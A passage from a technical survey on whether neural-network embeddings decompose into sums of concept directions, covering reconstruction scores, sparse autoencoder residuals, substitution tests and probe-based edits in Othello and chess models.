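4. Compare the prediction with the true embedding by squared error, by cosine and by retrieval. Retrieval counts how often the true embedding is among the nearest to the prediction. With the nearest five, the score is called Hits@5.
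5. Shuffle the concept labels among the inputs, repeat everything many times, and compare the real scores with the shuffled ones.

Step 2 uses least squares because averaging by value fails when the grid is missing a combination. Deleting the third coordinate makes the four shapes perfectly additive, but averages over the other three shapes still predict $(1, 0.33)$ for the red square instead of $(3, 1)$. All the remaining red shapes are circles, so the average for red also includes the effect of being a circle.

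The remaining inputs must also determine the prediction. Uselis and colleagues show that an exactly additive grid of $k$ concepts with $n$ values each can be rebuilt from only $1 + k(n-1)$ well-chosen combinations, such as one anchor and all those that differ from it in a single concept. For four concepts with ten values each, 37 combinations would predict the other 9,963. But predicting a combination that differs from the anchor in all four concepts means adding four of these single-concept variants and subtracting the anchor three times, which triples the size of any interaction in the anchor's state. If additivity is only approximate, it is safer to use more data and a design that relies less on one anchor.

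We need several scores because each can be misleading. Cosine is insensitive to errors when all the embeddings share a large component. The prediction $(3, 1, -3)$ has a cosine of 0.48 with the true state. If every state also had a fourth coordinate equal to 20, the cosine would be 0.98 with the same error. Squared error avoids this problem but depends on the scale of the embeddings, so it is hard to compare across models. Retrieval is unaffected by the shared component or the scale, but it can succeed with a large residual if the other candidates are further away.

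Shuffling the labels shows how well the method scores when the labels carry no information about the embeddings. It doesn't change the embeddings, the number of directions or the frequency of each concept, so a high score with shuffled labels means the method can score well on this data without informative labels.

### Tree reconstruction error and ideal words

Earlier work measured how well sums fit, but often on the same inputs used to find the directions. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a general measure called tree reconstruction error. The user supplies an analysis $d_i$ of each input $x_i$ into parts, a rule for combining vectors, and a distance $\delta$. An optimiser then searches for one vector per part, collected in $\eta$, to minimise

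$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(f(x_i),\, \hat{f}_\eta(d_i)\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's representation and $\hat{f}_\eta(d_i)$ is the one built from the parts. With addition as the rule and squared distance as $\delta$, this is the average squared residual of an additive reconstruction. Andreas also proved that the rule can't be left completely free. If every input has its own analysis, some rule always gives zero error, because it can assign each pair of parts whatever vector the model happened to produce.

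When two-word phrases were rebuilt by addition, the error, measured by cosine distance, tended to be lower for phrases whose meaning people judged to follow from their words, though the correlation was only −0.34. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had low errors, while "lip service" and "nest egg" had high ones.

A representation could have a low reconstruction error and still perform poorly. Andreas trained 100 pairs of small networks to communicate. In each pair, one network described two objects in a string of characters, and the other had to identify them. A third of the possible object pairs were left out of training. Codes with a lower error had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but they performed worse overall. Many of them were trivial, such as sending the same message every time, which is easy to rebuild from parts. Some network pairs with a high error handled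 new objects as well as those with a low error. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) controlled for representations that are easy to decompose by dividing the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) later applied the measure to phrases in language models, using each phrase's syntax to split it in two.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), by Matthew Trager and colleagues, applied additive reconstruction to models that embed images and text together, such as CLIP. Its "ideal words" are vectors that add up to the embeddings of longer phrases. The ideal word for "green" is computed by averaging the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a green house" over many objects. It differs from the embedding of the word "green" because a text encoder processes words in context, and "house" changes what "green"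 contributes. Trager and colleagues concluded that sums of ideal words often approximate phrase embeddings well, and used them for classification, for removing biases and for controlling generated images. Like the method of factor averages, ideal words are computed from whole combinations, so there is no need to assume that an isolated word has the right vector.

### Sentences, words and film viewers

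Guo and colleagues applied the held-out protocol to several kinds of embedding. Their 2,458 sentences, labelled with 47 concepts, contained only 90 combinations of concepts. They averaged the sentence embeddings within each combination, then predicted each average from directions fitted to the other 89. The held-out test matters here because the fit has up to 47 free vectors for 90 averages. If all 47 are independent, leaving a combination out roughly doubles the typical residual.

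All the models date from 2024 or earlier. SBERT is a small sentence-embedding model built on BERT, an older language model. The last column gives the improvement in cosine over shuffled labels as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Guo and colleagues also used this comparison for BERT and SBERT.

| Model | Cosine | Shuffled | Hits@5 | Shuffled | Share of possible cosine gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
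| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| BERT, fully trained | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The sums also work for unseen combinations. For SBERT, the correct average was among the five nearest to the sum 59% of the time, compared with about 4% for shuffled labels. Llama's cosine of 0.94 is higher than SBERT's 0.78 mostly because all of Llama's embeddings share a component, which raises the shuffled score as well.

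Untrained BERT is the extreme case. Its cosine is almost perfect, and shuffling the labels makes practically no difference, because the embeddings almost coincide and the cosine can't show the small differences between them. In the retrieval test, however, untrained BERT found the correct average 44% of the time, ten times as often as with shuffled labels and nearly as often as the fully trained model. These retrieval scores are evidence against Guo and colleagues' conclusion that untrained embeddings don't capture conceptual relationships and that additivity emerges during training.

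A likely explanation is that sentences about the same concepts share words. Requests that mention a cinema tend to contain words like "playing" and "theatre", and even random layers preserve a good deal of information about which words a sentence contains. SBERT's results by layer fit this explanation. Hits@5 was already 0.59 at layer 0, before any of the six layers had been applied. It peaked at 0.66 at layer 4 and was back to 0.59 at the end. The trained layers add something, but much of the additivity may come from averaging word vectors. A comparison with shuffled labels can't reveal this, because shuffling also breaks the link between concepts and words, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful second baseline.

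Guo and colleagues also reported that additivity rises through SBERT's layers and then drops abruptly at the last one, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled cosine falls even more, from 0.83 to 0.49, and the share of the possible gain drops only from 0.66 to 0.56, so much of the apparent drop in additivity comes from the embeddings spreading out. The cosine also changes more than the share during BERT's training. It rises from 0.88 after 20,000 steps to 0.95 after two million, while the share rises only from 0.47 to 0.49.

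The sentence tests rebuilt only averages of about 27 sentence embeddings each, never the embedding of a single sentence. This is a more basic limitation, because averaging removes most of what is particular to one sentence. Guo and colleagues similarly averaged the embeddings of 6,040 users of a film-rating site into 14 groups by gender and age, and got a cosine of 0.97. The only test on individual vectors used word2vec embeddings of 278 words, such as "weightily". Its cosine was 0.44, and its squared error was only 9% below the best result with shuffled labels. The low score may partly reflect the older model or the difficulty of word endings, but it's a reason not to assume the sentence scores hold for single encoded states.

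### Does generalisation require additive embeddings?

Uselis and colleagues asked whether a model has to have additive embeddings if simple readouts are to work on unseen combinations. They keep the embeddings fixed and train a linear readout for each concept on a small set of combinations. They then state three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** every combination of concept values has some region of the space where the readouts would report it.
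- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations are correct on all combinations.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give exactly the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem covers concepts with two values each. A permitted training set contains either just over half of all combinations, or one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold, each embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference between the vectors for a concept's two values must be orthogonal to the corresponding difference for every other concept.

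The proof relies on a known result about training. When a linear readout can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual classification loss turns it towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. We can scale the readout's score $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ for concept $i$ so that the nearest examples score exactly +1 and −1. For the small training sets, the argument then runs as follows:

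1. By stability, every permitted training set gives the same $w_i$ and $b_i$, because two linear readouts can't agree everywhere unless they are identical.
2. In a set made of one combination and its neighbours, only one example has the less common value of concept $i$. The boundary must have a nearest example on each side, so this lone example scores exactly +1 or −1. Any combination can be the lone example in some permitted set. Every combination therefore scores +1 or −1, whatever its other concepts are.
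3. The vector $w_i$ lies along the shortest line from the lone example to a point among the others, which may be a weighted average of several. Take a combination and its neighbour in concept $i$, and compare the training set centred on each. On any other concept, the scores of the two end points must sum to +2 or −2, which is possible only if neither average includes an example that differs in that concept. The line therefore joins the combination directly to its neighbour.
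4. Changing concept $i$ thus always moves the state by the same vector, $2w_i/\|w_i\|^2$, up to sign. This is linear factorisation.
5. That move leaves the scores of all other concepts unchanged, so $w_j \cdot w_i = 0$ for every other concept $j$, and the concept differences are orthogonal.

The coloured shapes show how an interaction breaks transfer. The second coordinate is a perfect readout of shape, but training without the red square doesn't find it. The maximum-margin readout is proportional to

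$$-0.3x_1 + x_2 - 0.9x_3 - 0.9$$

which gives 1.9 for the blue square and −1.9 for both circles. For the red square it gives −1.7, so it calls the red square a circle. The existence of a perfect linear readout is therefore not enough. Uselis and colleagues constructed other perfectly readable grids whose $R^2$ was as low as 0.32.

Orthogonality has a different status from additivity. In the earlier example of French and formal sentences, the two contributions, $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, add exactly but are 45 degrees apart. Leave out formal English, at $(2, 2)$, and train a maximum-margin readout for French on the other three kinds of sentence. The boundary falls where the first coordinate is 1, so the readout wrongly labels formal English as French. But adding and subtracting the three known states predicts the missing one perfectly:

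$$(4, 2) - (2, 0) + (0, 0) = (2, 2)$$

A least-squares readout fitted to the same three states also gets formal English right. Additive reconstruction therefore doesn't require orthogonality, though readouts trained in one common way do require it to transfer. Uselis and colleagues note that when embeddings are additive but not orthogonal, one can recover the directions and construct correct readouts from them, even though standard training may not find those readouts. They also proved that when embeddings are both additive and orthogonal, standard training on the permitted sets always succeeds for two-valued concepts.

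They also proved that linear readouts for $k$ concepts need at least $k$ dimensions if every combination can occur, however many values each concept has. If a concept has two values, its readout divides the space with one flat boundary. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, so they need at least three dimensions. Superposition can still store a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions because it relies on most combinations never occurring.

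The weakest premise is exact stability, which requires readouts trained on different small samples to give identical probabilities for every possible input. Real readouts don't do this. The theorem also doesn't establish how close to additive the embeddings must be when its requirements hold only approximately, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a version for average or approximate stability is still to come. They also idealise training by retraining only the readouts, whereas a real embedding model was itself trained once, on one dataset.

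### How close image models come

The measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO used three sets of images with known concepts. PUG-Animal has 39,168 rendered pictures of animals that vary in species, background, size and texture. dSprites has 180,000 images of simple shapes with six concepts, and MPI3D has 64,800 photographs of real objects with seven. Many of these concepts have more than two values, so the tests use a natural extension of the theorem, and Uselis and colleagues did not prove that extension.

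The scores reported earlier, 0.4 to 0.6 for trained models and 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline, use directions averaged over all combinations, including the ones being rebuilt. Including them makes little difference on grids this large. PUG-Animal has 135 free vectors for 39,168 combinations, so leaving out one combination would lengthen its residual by only about 0.3%. Leaving out every picture of one animal against one background would be a stricter test, just as leaving out red squares of every size was.

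The random baseline's scores are too high to come from fitting noise. With shuffled labels on PUG-Animal, 135 free vectors would explain only about 0.3% of the variance on average, not counting any selection of directions by the probes. Some of the baseline's additivity probably comes from the images themselves, since moving a shape or changing the background alters the pixels in a regular way. The gap between trained and random models is therefore the better measure of what training contributes.

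Whitening made the scores stricter. Uselis and colleagues illustrate why with a two-concept space in which one concept dominates and the states carry no information about the other. The raw $R^2$ is 0.991, and whitening lowers it to 0.564. The whitened score is still above 0.5, even though the states encode only one of the two concepts. A score of 0.5 for a real model could therefore mean that every concept is roughly half additive, or that some are largely additive and others hardly at all. Reporting a separate score for each concept's readout directions would help distinguish these cases.

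Uselis and colleagues restricted these scores to the part of the space that the probes use because a large model encodes much more than the concepts in a dataset. But this also removes any interaction that doesn't affect the probes' outputs. They considered an idealised case where each probe gives one fixed score when its concept value is present and another when it is absent. They proved that factor averages then rebuild a vector with exactly the same probe scores as the real embedding. The rest of the vector can be completely different, and the restriction hides that difference.

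Uselis and colleagues measured angles in the full space instead. The average absolute cosine was about 0.1 between directions for different concepts and about 0.54 between directions for values of the same concept. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would average only about 0.03, so random directions in a space that used all its dimensions equally would be closer to perpendicular than the directions for different concepts are in trained models.

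The most direct evidence about generalisation comes from comparing models. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. On all three datasets, models with a higher $R^2$ tended to have more accurate probes, and the untrained network had the lowest $R^2$ and probe accuracy. The pattern held when they changed the share of combinations used for training, although it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D where accuracy was already close to perfect. It also held when they used CLIP-style text embeddings as the readouts.

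This correlation doesn't show that additivity causes the accuracy, since larger size or better training could improve both. Accuracy measures only whether a readout gives the right label for the real embedding of an unseen combination. In the French example, a readout fails on one of the states even though they are perfectly additive, and some grids are perfectly readable despite a low $R^2$. Anyone using a rebuilt embedding therefore has to test the rebuilt vector itself, even if the model's probes generalise well.

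## Putting the rebuilt vector back into the model

The scores so far measure how close a sum comes to the original vector. But errors of the same size may have a large effect on the model's later layers or almost none. A rebuilt state should therefore also be tested by substituting it for the original and running the rest of the model on it.

### Why distance is not enough

In the earlier example of questions and statements, the question direction explained only about 1% of the variance. If the later layers use only that direction, rebuilding it alone leaves the output unchanged. Rebuilding the other coordinate alone gives an $R^2$ of about 99% but removes everything those layers use.

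The change in a language model's output is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $P_i$ before the replacement and $Q_i$ after it, the divergence is $\sum_i P_i \ln(P_i/Q_i)$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For a small residual $r$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} F r$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction in the state. Suppose a state has 768 dimensions and the output is equally sensitive to 50 of them and insensitive to the rest. A random error has on average 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. An error of the same length that lies entirely within them does about 15 times as much damage.

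End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, the state. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that these SAEs leave large errors that change the output little. When they moved states further along the direction of an end-to-end SAE's error, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose steeply. That is a substantial distance, given that two real states at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

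### The substitution test

The usual measure of damage is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The test has five steps:

1. Run the model on some text, and record its loss $L_{\text{orig}}$ and its state at one layer for every token.
2. Rebuild each state from the concept directions.
3. Run the model again with the rebuilt states in place of the originals at that layer. The later layers compute from them as usual. Call the loss $L_{\text{rec}}$.
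4. Run it a third time with zeros in place of the states, and call the loss $L_{\text{zero}}$.
5. Compute the share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Adding the residual back to the rebuilt states should return the loss to exactly $L_{\text{orig}}$, which is a useful check on the code.

Suppose the three losses are 3.0 for the original, 3.3 for the reconstruction and 12.0 for zeros. The loss recovered is $8.7/9$, or 97%. But the 0.3 rise in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) by 26%, since $e^{-0.3} = 0.74$. The score is high because zeroing the whole state raises the loss so much that almost any replacement would score well. If the replaced vector were the output of one small component, zeroing it might raise the loss only to 3.6, and the same 0.3 rise would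 then give a score of 50%.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on the move lists of 94 million online chess games. They trained an SAE with 12,288 atoms on each layer's 768-dimensional states. On average over the layers, the reconstructions had a cosine of 0.97 with the originals and recovered 95% of the loss, but putting them back into the model still raised the loss by 0.25.

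For scale, Davis and colleagues report a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 2.26 for their model and 3.49 for an older chess model, so the losses differ by 0.43. The older model's first choice was the actual next token 60% of the time, compared with 71% for the new one. Inserting a single SAE raised the loss by more than half of the 0.43 gap on average. At the worst layer the loss rose by 0.55, more than the whole gap, although no layer's score was below 89%. The comparison is rough because the model's loss without an SAE was somewhat higher in the SAE tests than its perplexity implies.

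Predictions can change even when the loss doesn't. Suppose the correct next word is "Paris", and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Lyon" and 0.1 to "Tuesday". If a reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities, the loss on this word is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42. The KL divergence and the raw increase in loss are therefore worth reporting alongside the percentage, as are the same scores for a baseline such as a dictionary of frozen random directions.

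### What the residual contains

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom) lists several possible reasons why models do worse on rebuilt states. The SAEs may be badly trained or need more active atoms, part of the signal may be too dense for a sparse sum, or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong. What we should expect to find in the residual depends on which explanation is right.

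Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the residual into two parts. They used least squares to find the linear map that best predicts the residual from the original state:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx + c}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{e}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Suppose an SAE has no atom for a concept that contributes $(0, 1)$, and the second coordinate contains nothing else. The residual is then the second coordinate of the state, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Now suppose the SAE has the atom, but its encoder sets coefficients below 0.5 to zero. The residual equals the coefficient below 0.5 and is zero above it, and no linear map can reproduce that jump. Missing concepts therefore tend to produce linear error, but not always. When concepts are in superposition, a linear map may not recover the missing one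 accurately, and some of its contribution then counts as nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues applied this to existing SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. They fitted the maps to 150,000 states and tested them on another 97,000. The maps typically predicted about half of the variance in the residual, with a range of 15% to 72%. The squared length of the residual was easier to predict, with an $R^2$ usually between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. The reconstructions were about 10% too short, but correcting their length would remove only some of the linear error, because the predicted errors had a cosine of about 0.5 with the states.

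As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the state's variance as long as the number of active atoms was fixed. With invented numbers, a small SAE might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, 15 points of it linear and 15 nonlinear, while a larger one might leave 20%, with 5 points linear and 15 nonlinear. If the pattern continues beyond the sizes tested, a larger dictionary alone will never bring the residual to zero. However, the nonlinear error did fall slightly with dictionary size in some other layers, and it also fell when the SAEs could use more atoms per state.

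A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause, though the atoms could still be wrong. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoder with an iterative solver that used the same number of atoms for each state. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

They also trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error. If the linear error consisted of missing concepts and the nonlinear error of something else, the linear error should be much easier to rebuild. But the new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error, a small difference. Automatic descriptions of the atoms were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on linear error. The split probably separates different material, but the linear error can't consist only of concepts the original SAE missed.

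Both parts affect the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstructions in Gemma 2 9B, the loss recovered was roughly proportional to its size. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines the components of Gemma 2 2B that make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the SAE errors from these components destroyed the model's performance on the task, but restoring a small group of SAE features in later layers fully recovered it. One explanation is that the errors contain intermediate results that later layers turn into features an SAE can represent.

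In the chess model, the SAEs probably lost some information about the board. Probes identified the contents of a square with up to 95% accuracy from the original states, but only 88% from the SAE coefficients. Probes on the model's input embeddings already scored 78%, partly because so many squares are empty.

### Errors worse than random ones

Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions much more than random vectors at the same distance from the original state, which suggested that SAE errors are particularly harmful. Lee and Heimersheim replicated the result but argued that the random vectors were an unfair baseline. Real states vary much more in some directions than in others, so a vector drawn equally from all directions mostly moves the state in ways that don't occur in real states.

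They therefore used the difference between two other real states as the direction of the error. By the additive model, this difference is

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big(z_i(x_1) - z_i(x_2)\big)\, d_i$$

so it is a mixture of concept directions with no constant. They also tried differences between artificial vectors with the same covariance as real states. An earlier baseline had moved each state towards another one, but this subtracts part of the original state, which is especially damaging. Over about 2 million tokens, the new baselines changed the output far more than the old random vectors did. At layer 6 they did about as much damage as the SAE errors. The match was less consistent at other layers, so the excess mostly disappeared but not everywhere.

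This result makes SAE errors less puzzling, but they are still harmful. An SAE error did about as much damage as a change of the same length from the new baseline, which amounts to changing a state's concepts at random.

In another experiment on GPT-2, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial states by adding SAE atoms together (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024). A real state is usually surrounded by a plateau, a region where small movements barely affect the output. The artificial states behaved more like real ones when the choice of atoms followed the statistics and geometry of real combinations, but even then they had no plateaus. GPT-2 is a very old model, but the result suggests that a sum of genuine atoms in plausible amounts may not affect a model as a real state would.

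### The board inside an Othello model

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a state should contain in language. Board games are easier because the moves determine the board exactly. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. It learned to predict legal next moves without ever being shown the board.

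In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes worked for the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" but not for black and white. Li and colleagues had needed nonlinear probes to read black and white, which reached 98.7% accuracy at the best layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the linear result and found that it held even in a one-layer model.

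The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on two things at once. Let $s$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $st = 1$. A linear readout $f$ of $s$ and $t$ always satisfies

$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1)$$

but a readout of colour would need the left side to be 2 and the right side −2. The accuracy of up to 75% that linear probes do reach for black and white comes mostly from an easier source. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the linear black-and-white readout gives no more than one can predict from where each player placed discs, ignoring all flips. For "mine" and "yours", the model's state added 18 percentage points to what the placements alone could predict.

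To check that the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for a square's new value to the state at every layer. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board. The table gives the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed:

| Change to one square | No edit | Edit with the nonlinear probe | Linear direction added |
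|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding one vector therefore worked as well as the older method, which repeatedly adjusted the state until the nonlinear probe produced the desired output. The result for removed discs is especially informative because a disc never leaves the board in real play.

The state may also contain no second copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed a square's probe directions from the states and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is good evidence that the linear information was gone. But 33% is oddly low, since always guessing the most likely value for each square at that point in the game gives about 62%. The new probe may have trained badly, or the score may weight the three labels equally.

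### Rebuilding a whole board state

Changing one square leaves most of the state untouched. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, went further and overwrote the entire state with one built from a board. His linear probe turns the model's 512 numbers into 192 scores, one for each of three values on 64 squares. He chose a desired score for every value, based on typical scores, and ran the probe backwards with its pseudo-inverse $W^{+}$:

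$$\hat{x} = W^{+}\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{192} \ell_j\, p_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is a desired score and $p_j$ is the corresponding column of $W^{+}$. The reconstruction is a sum with one direction for each value of each square. These 192 directions span at most 192 dimensions, so the new state has no component in at least 320 of the 512 dimensions.

Baldwin tried about 28,000 such replacements, giving the model the board from one game and the moves from another. The predictions were imperfect, but when the board was replaced in the middle layers, the model could still clearly separate the new board's legal moves from illegal ones. Layers 4 and 5 worked best. If the board was replaced earlier, later layers could restore the old one from the real moves, and if it was replaced later, the new state lacked calculations that the model needed to choose a move.

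A whole-board sum can therefore be good enough for the model to use, but Baldwin did not report explained variance, so we can't tell how much of a normal state the sum accounts for. The pseudo-inverse also finds the shortest vector with the desired probe scores rather than the average state for that board. Fitting square directions to real states by least squares and testing them on new games would directly measure what the sum leaves out.

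The state is known to contain some information that the squares leave out. Nanda and colleagues could read which discs had just flipped, with an F1 score of up to 97%, and Baldwin could read whose turn it was with more than 99% accuracy. The state also contains progress towards computing the legal moves. Late in the game, the model often computed all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it computed the complete board, which suggests a shortcut that doesn't need every square. Editing the board in those positions still changed the moves correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model apparently uses both routes.

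Chess adds a further level, because each occupied square has both a piece and a colour. Davis and colleagues found that the probe direction for a black pawn on a square was close to the sum of separate directions for "black" and "pawn", and the same held for the other pieces. These directions are used to read information out of the vector, and are not the contributions that add up to it. They also tested edits by subtracting the direction for the piece that the model was about to move. They measured success by the probability the model gave to moves that were legal without that piece. These edits succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits using directions based on SAEs.

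In both games, probes were most accurate at later layers than those where edits worked best. In the chess model, probe accuracy peaked around layers 7 and 8, but edits were more successful at earlier layers. Someone choosing where to put a rebuilt state should test several layers instead of picking the one with the most accurate probe.

### Adding several directions at once

Adding several directions can cause interference, because each one may also change the readings of the other concepts. The earlier French example shows how these side effects build up. In that unbalanced dataset, the difference of means was $(3, 1)$ for French and $(3, 2)$ for formal. We can add them to the informal English sentence at $(0, 0)$, where the correct state for formal French is $(4, 2)$:

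| Vector added | Result | French reading | Formal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | $(3, 1)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Formal | $(3, 2)$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | $(6, 3)$ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two-thirds of both | $(4, 2)$ | 1 | 1 |

Reducing both amounts to two-thirds cancels the interference exactly, but only for this pair of changes. To make the sentence French and leave it informal, we would have to add $4/3$ of the French vector and subtract $2/3$ of the formal one. If we tune the amounts for each edit, faulty directions can appear to add correctly.

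In the most systematic test of combined edits, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*) changed one or more squares at once in OthelloGPT by adding the linear probe directions. Across 1,000 test positions, the errors stayed close to zero even for combined edits. But for each position they tried every combination of ten strengths per square, or 1,000 combinations for three squares. The result therefore shows that some weighted sum of the directions produces the right moves, but not that each square has a fixed contribution that works whatever else changes.

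Individual cases show both success and interference. Davis and colleagues used one vector to change four squares of a chess position. Before the edit, White had advanced the pawn in front of the king and Black had advanced the pawn in front of the queen, and the model gave 76% probability to capturing Black's pawn. The edit added black pawns on two squares and removed them from two others, as if Black had instead advanced the pawn in front of the king. This blocked White's advanced pawn, and the model gave that pawn's moves almost no probability. It gave 76% to advancing the pawn in front of White's queen, which is legal.

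In Othello, Baldwin flipped a disc in the corner square A1, which should not have affected the legal moves in that position. The model's representation of the neighbouring square B2 flipped too, and the model wrongly gave a low probability to a move that depended on B2. The probe directions for the two squares overlap, either because the model's own directions do or because the probe had learned that neighbouring squares often match. Baldwin thought changing ten or more discs this way would be infeasible, so he replaced the whole state.

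Adding a large sum of directions to a state also shrinks the state's original content, even when the directions are orthogonal, because transformers usually rescale a state to a standard length before each layer processes it. Suppose a state has length 10, and we add vectors of length 5 at right angles to it and to each other. After rescaling, adding one such vector reduces the original content to 89% of its former size, and adding four reduces it to 71%. The chess model tolerated moderate edits, but its output became nonsense when Davis and colleagues made the added vector more than about five times as long as the normalised state.

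Concepts that depend on one another are even harder to edit. Baldwin trained another Othello model on games whose players had a favourite corner and chose the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. A probe could identify the corner with 99% accuracy, but adding its direction only partly changed the model's preference. With a stronger edit, the model gave similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not. The edit also immediately disrupted the model's representation of the board. A player's favourite corner tends to fill with that player's discs, so the corner direction probably also encoded part of the board.

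## Testing whether the directions found are the right ones

A rebuilt state can pass the substitution test even if it is a sum of the wrong directions. The later layers receive only the total, so any vectors with the same total would have the same effect. Wrong directions cause errors later, when someone names an atom, changes one coefficient or predicts a combination that was missing from the data. Researchers can catch them earlier by planting known directions in artificial data, comparing trained dictionaries with random ones, withholding combinations of concepts, and retraining the same dictionary from a different random start.

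### Artificial data with known directions

With artificial data, we can choose the true directions and then look for them among the learned atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial state by adding about 20 of them, with coefficients around 1. They trained four kinds of SAE on these states, each with the correct settings of 3,200 atoms and 20 active at a time.

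When all the directions were equally common, three kinds of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on the number of atoms per state, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

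An explained variance of 67% sounds substantial, but a dictionary this large can come close to it without any training. Suppose all 3,200 atoms point in random directions. For any given state, the $k = 20$ atoms that point closest to it have a typical cosine of about $c = 0.28$ with it. When we add them, their parts along the state reinforce one another, while the parts at right angles to it point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. With the best overall scale, the sum explains roughly

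$$\frac{kc^2}{kc^2 + 1 - c^2} = \frac{1.57}{1.57 + 0.92} \approx 0.63$$

of the state's squared length. The three SAEs that failed therefore did little better than random atoms would have done.

The task was hard but possible, since TopK found nearly all the directions in the same data. TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues made some directions much rarer than others, as in real dictionaries. The most common direction could appear in about one state in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

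Explained variance can stay high when a dictionary misses rare directions, because those directions contribute so little to it. In data with these frequencies, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of the variance, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A dictionary could therefore miss more than half the concepts and still explain nearly 99% of the variance.

The directions in these experiments occurred independently of one another, but real concepts don't, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a published set of artificial data with correlated directions. A TopK SAE with 20 active atoms and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 both explained about 89% to 90% of the variance. The average cosine between a true direction and its closest atom was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK, so two dictionaries with almost the same residual again differed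 in how well they matched the true directions.

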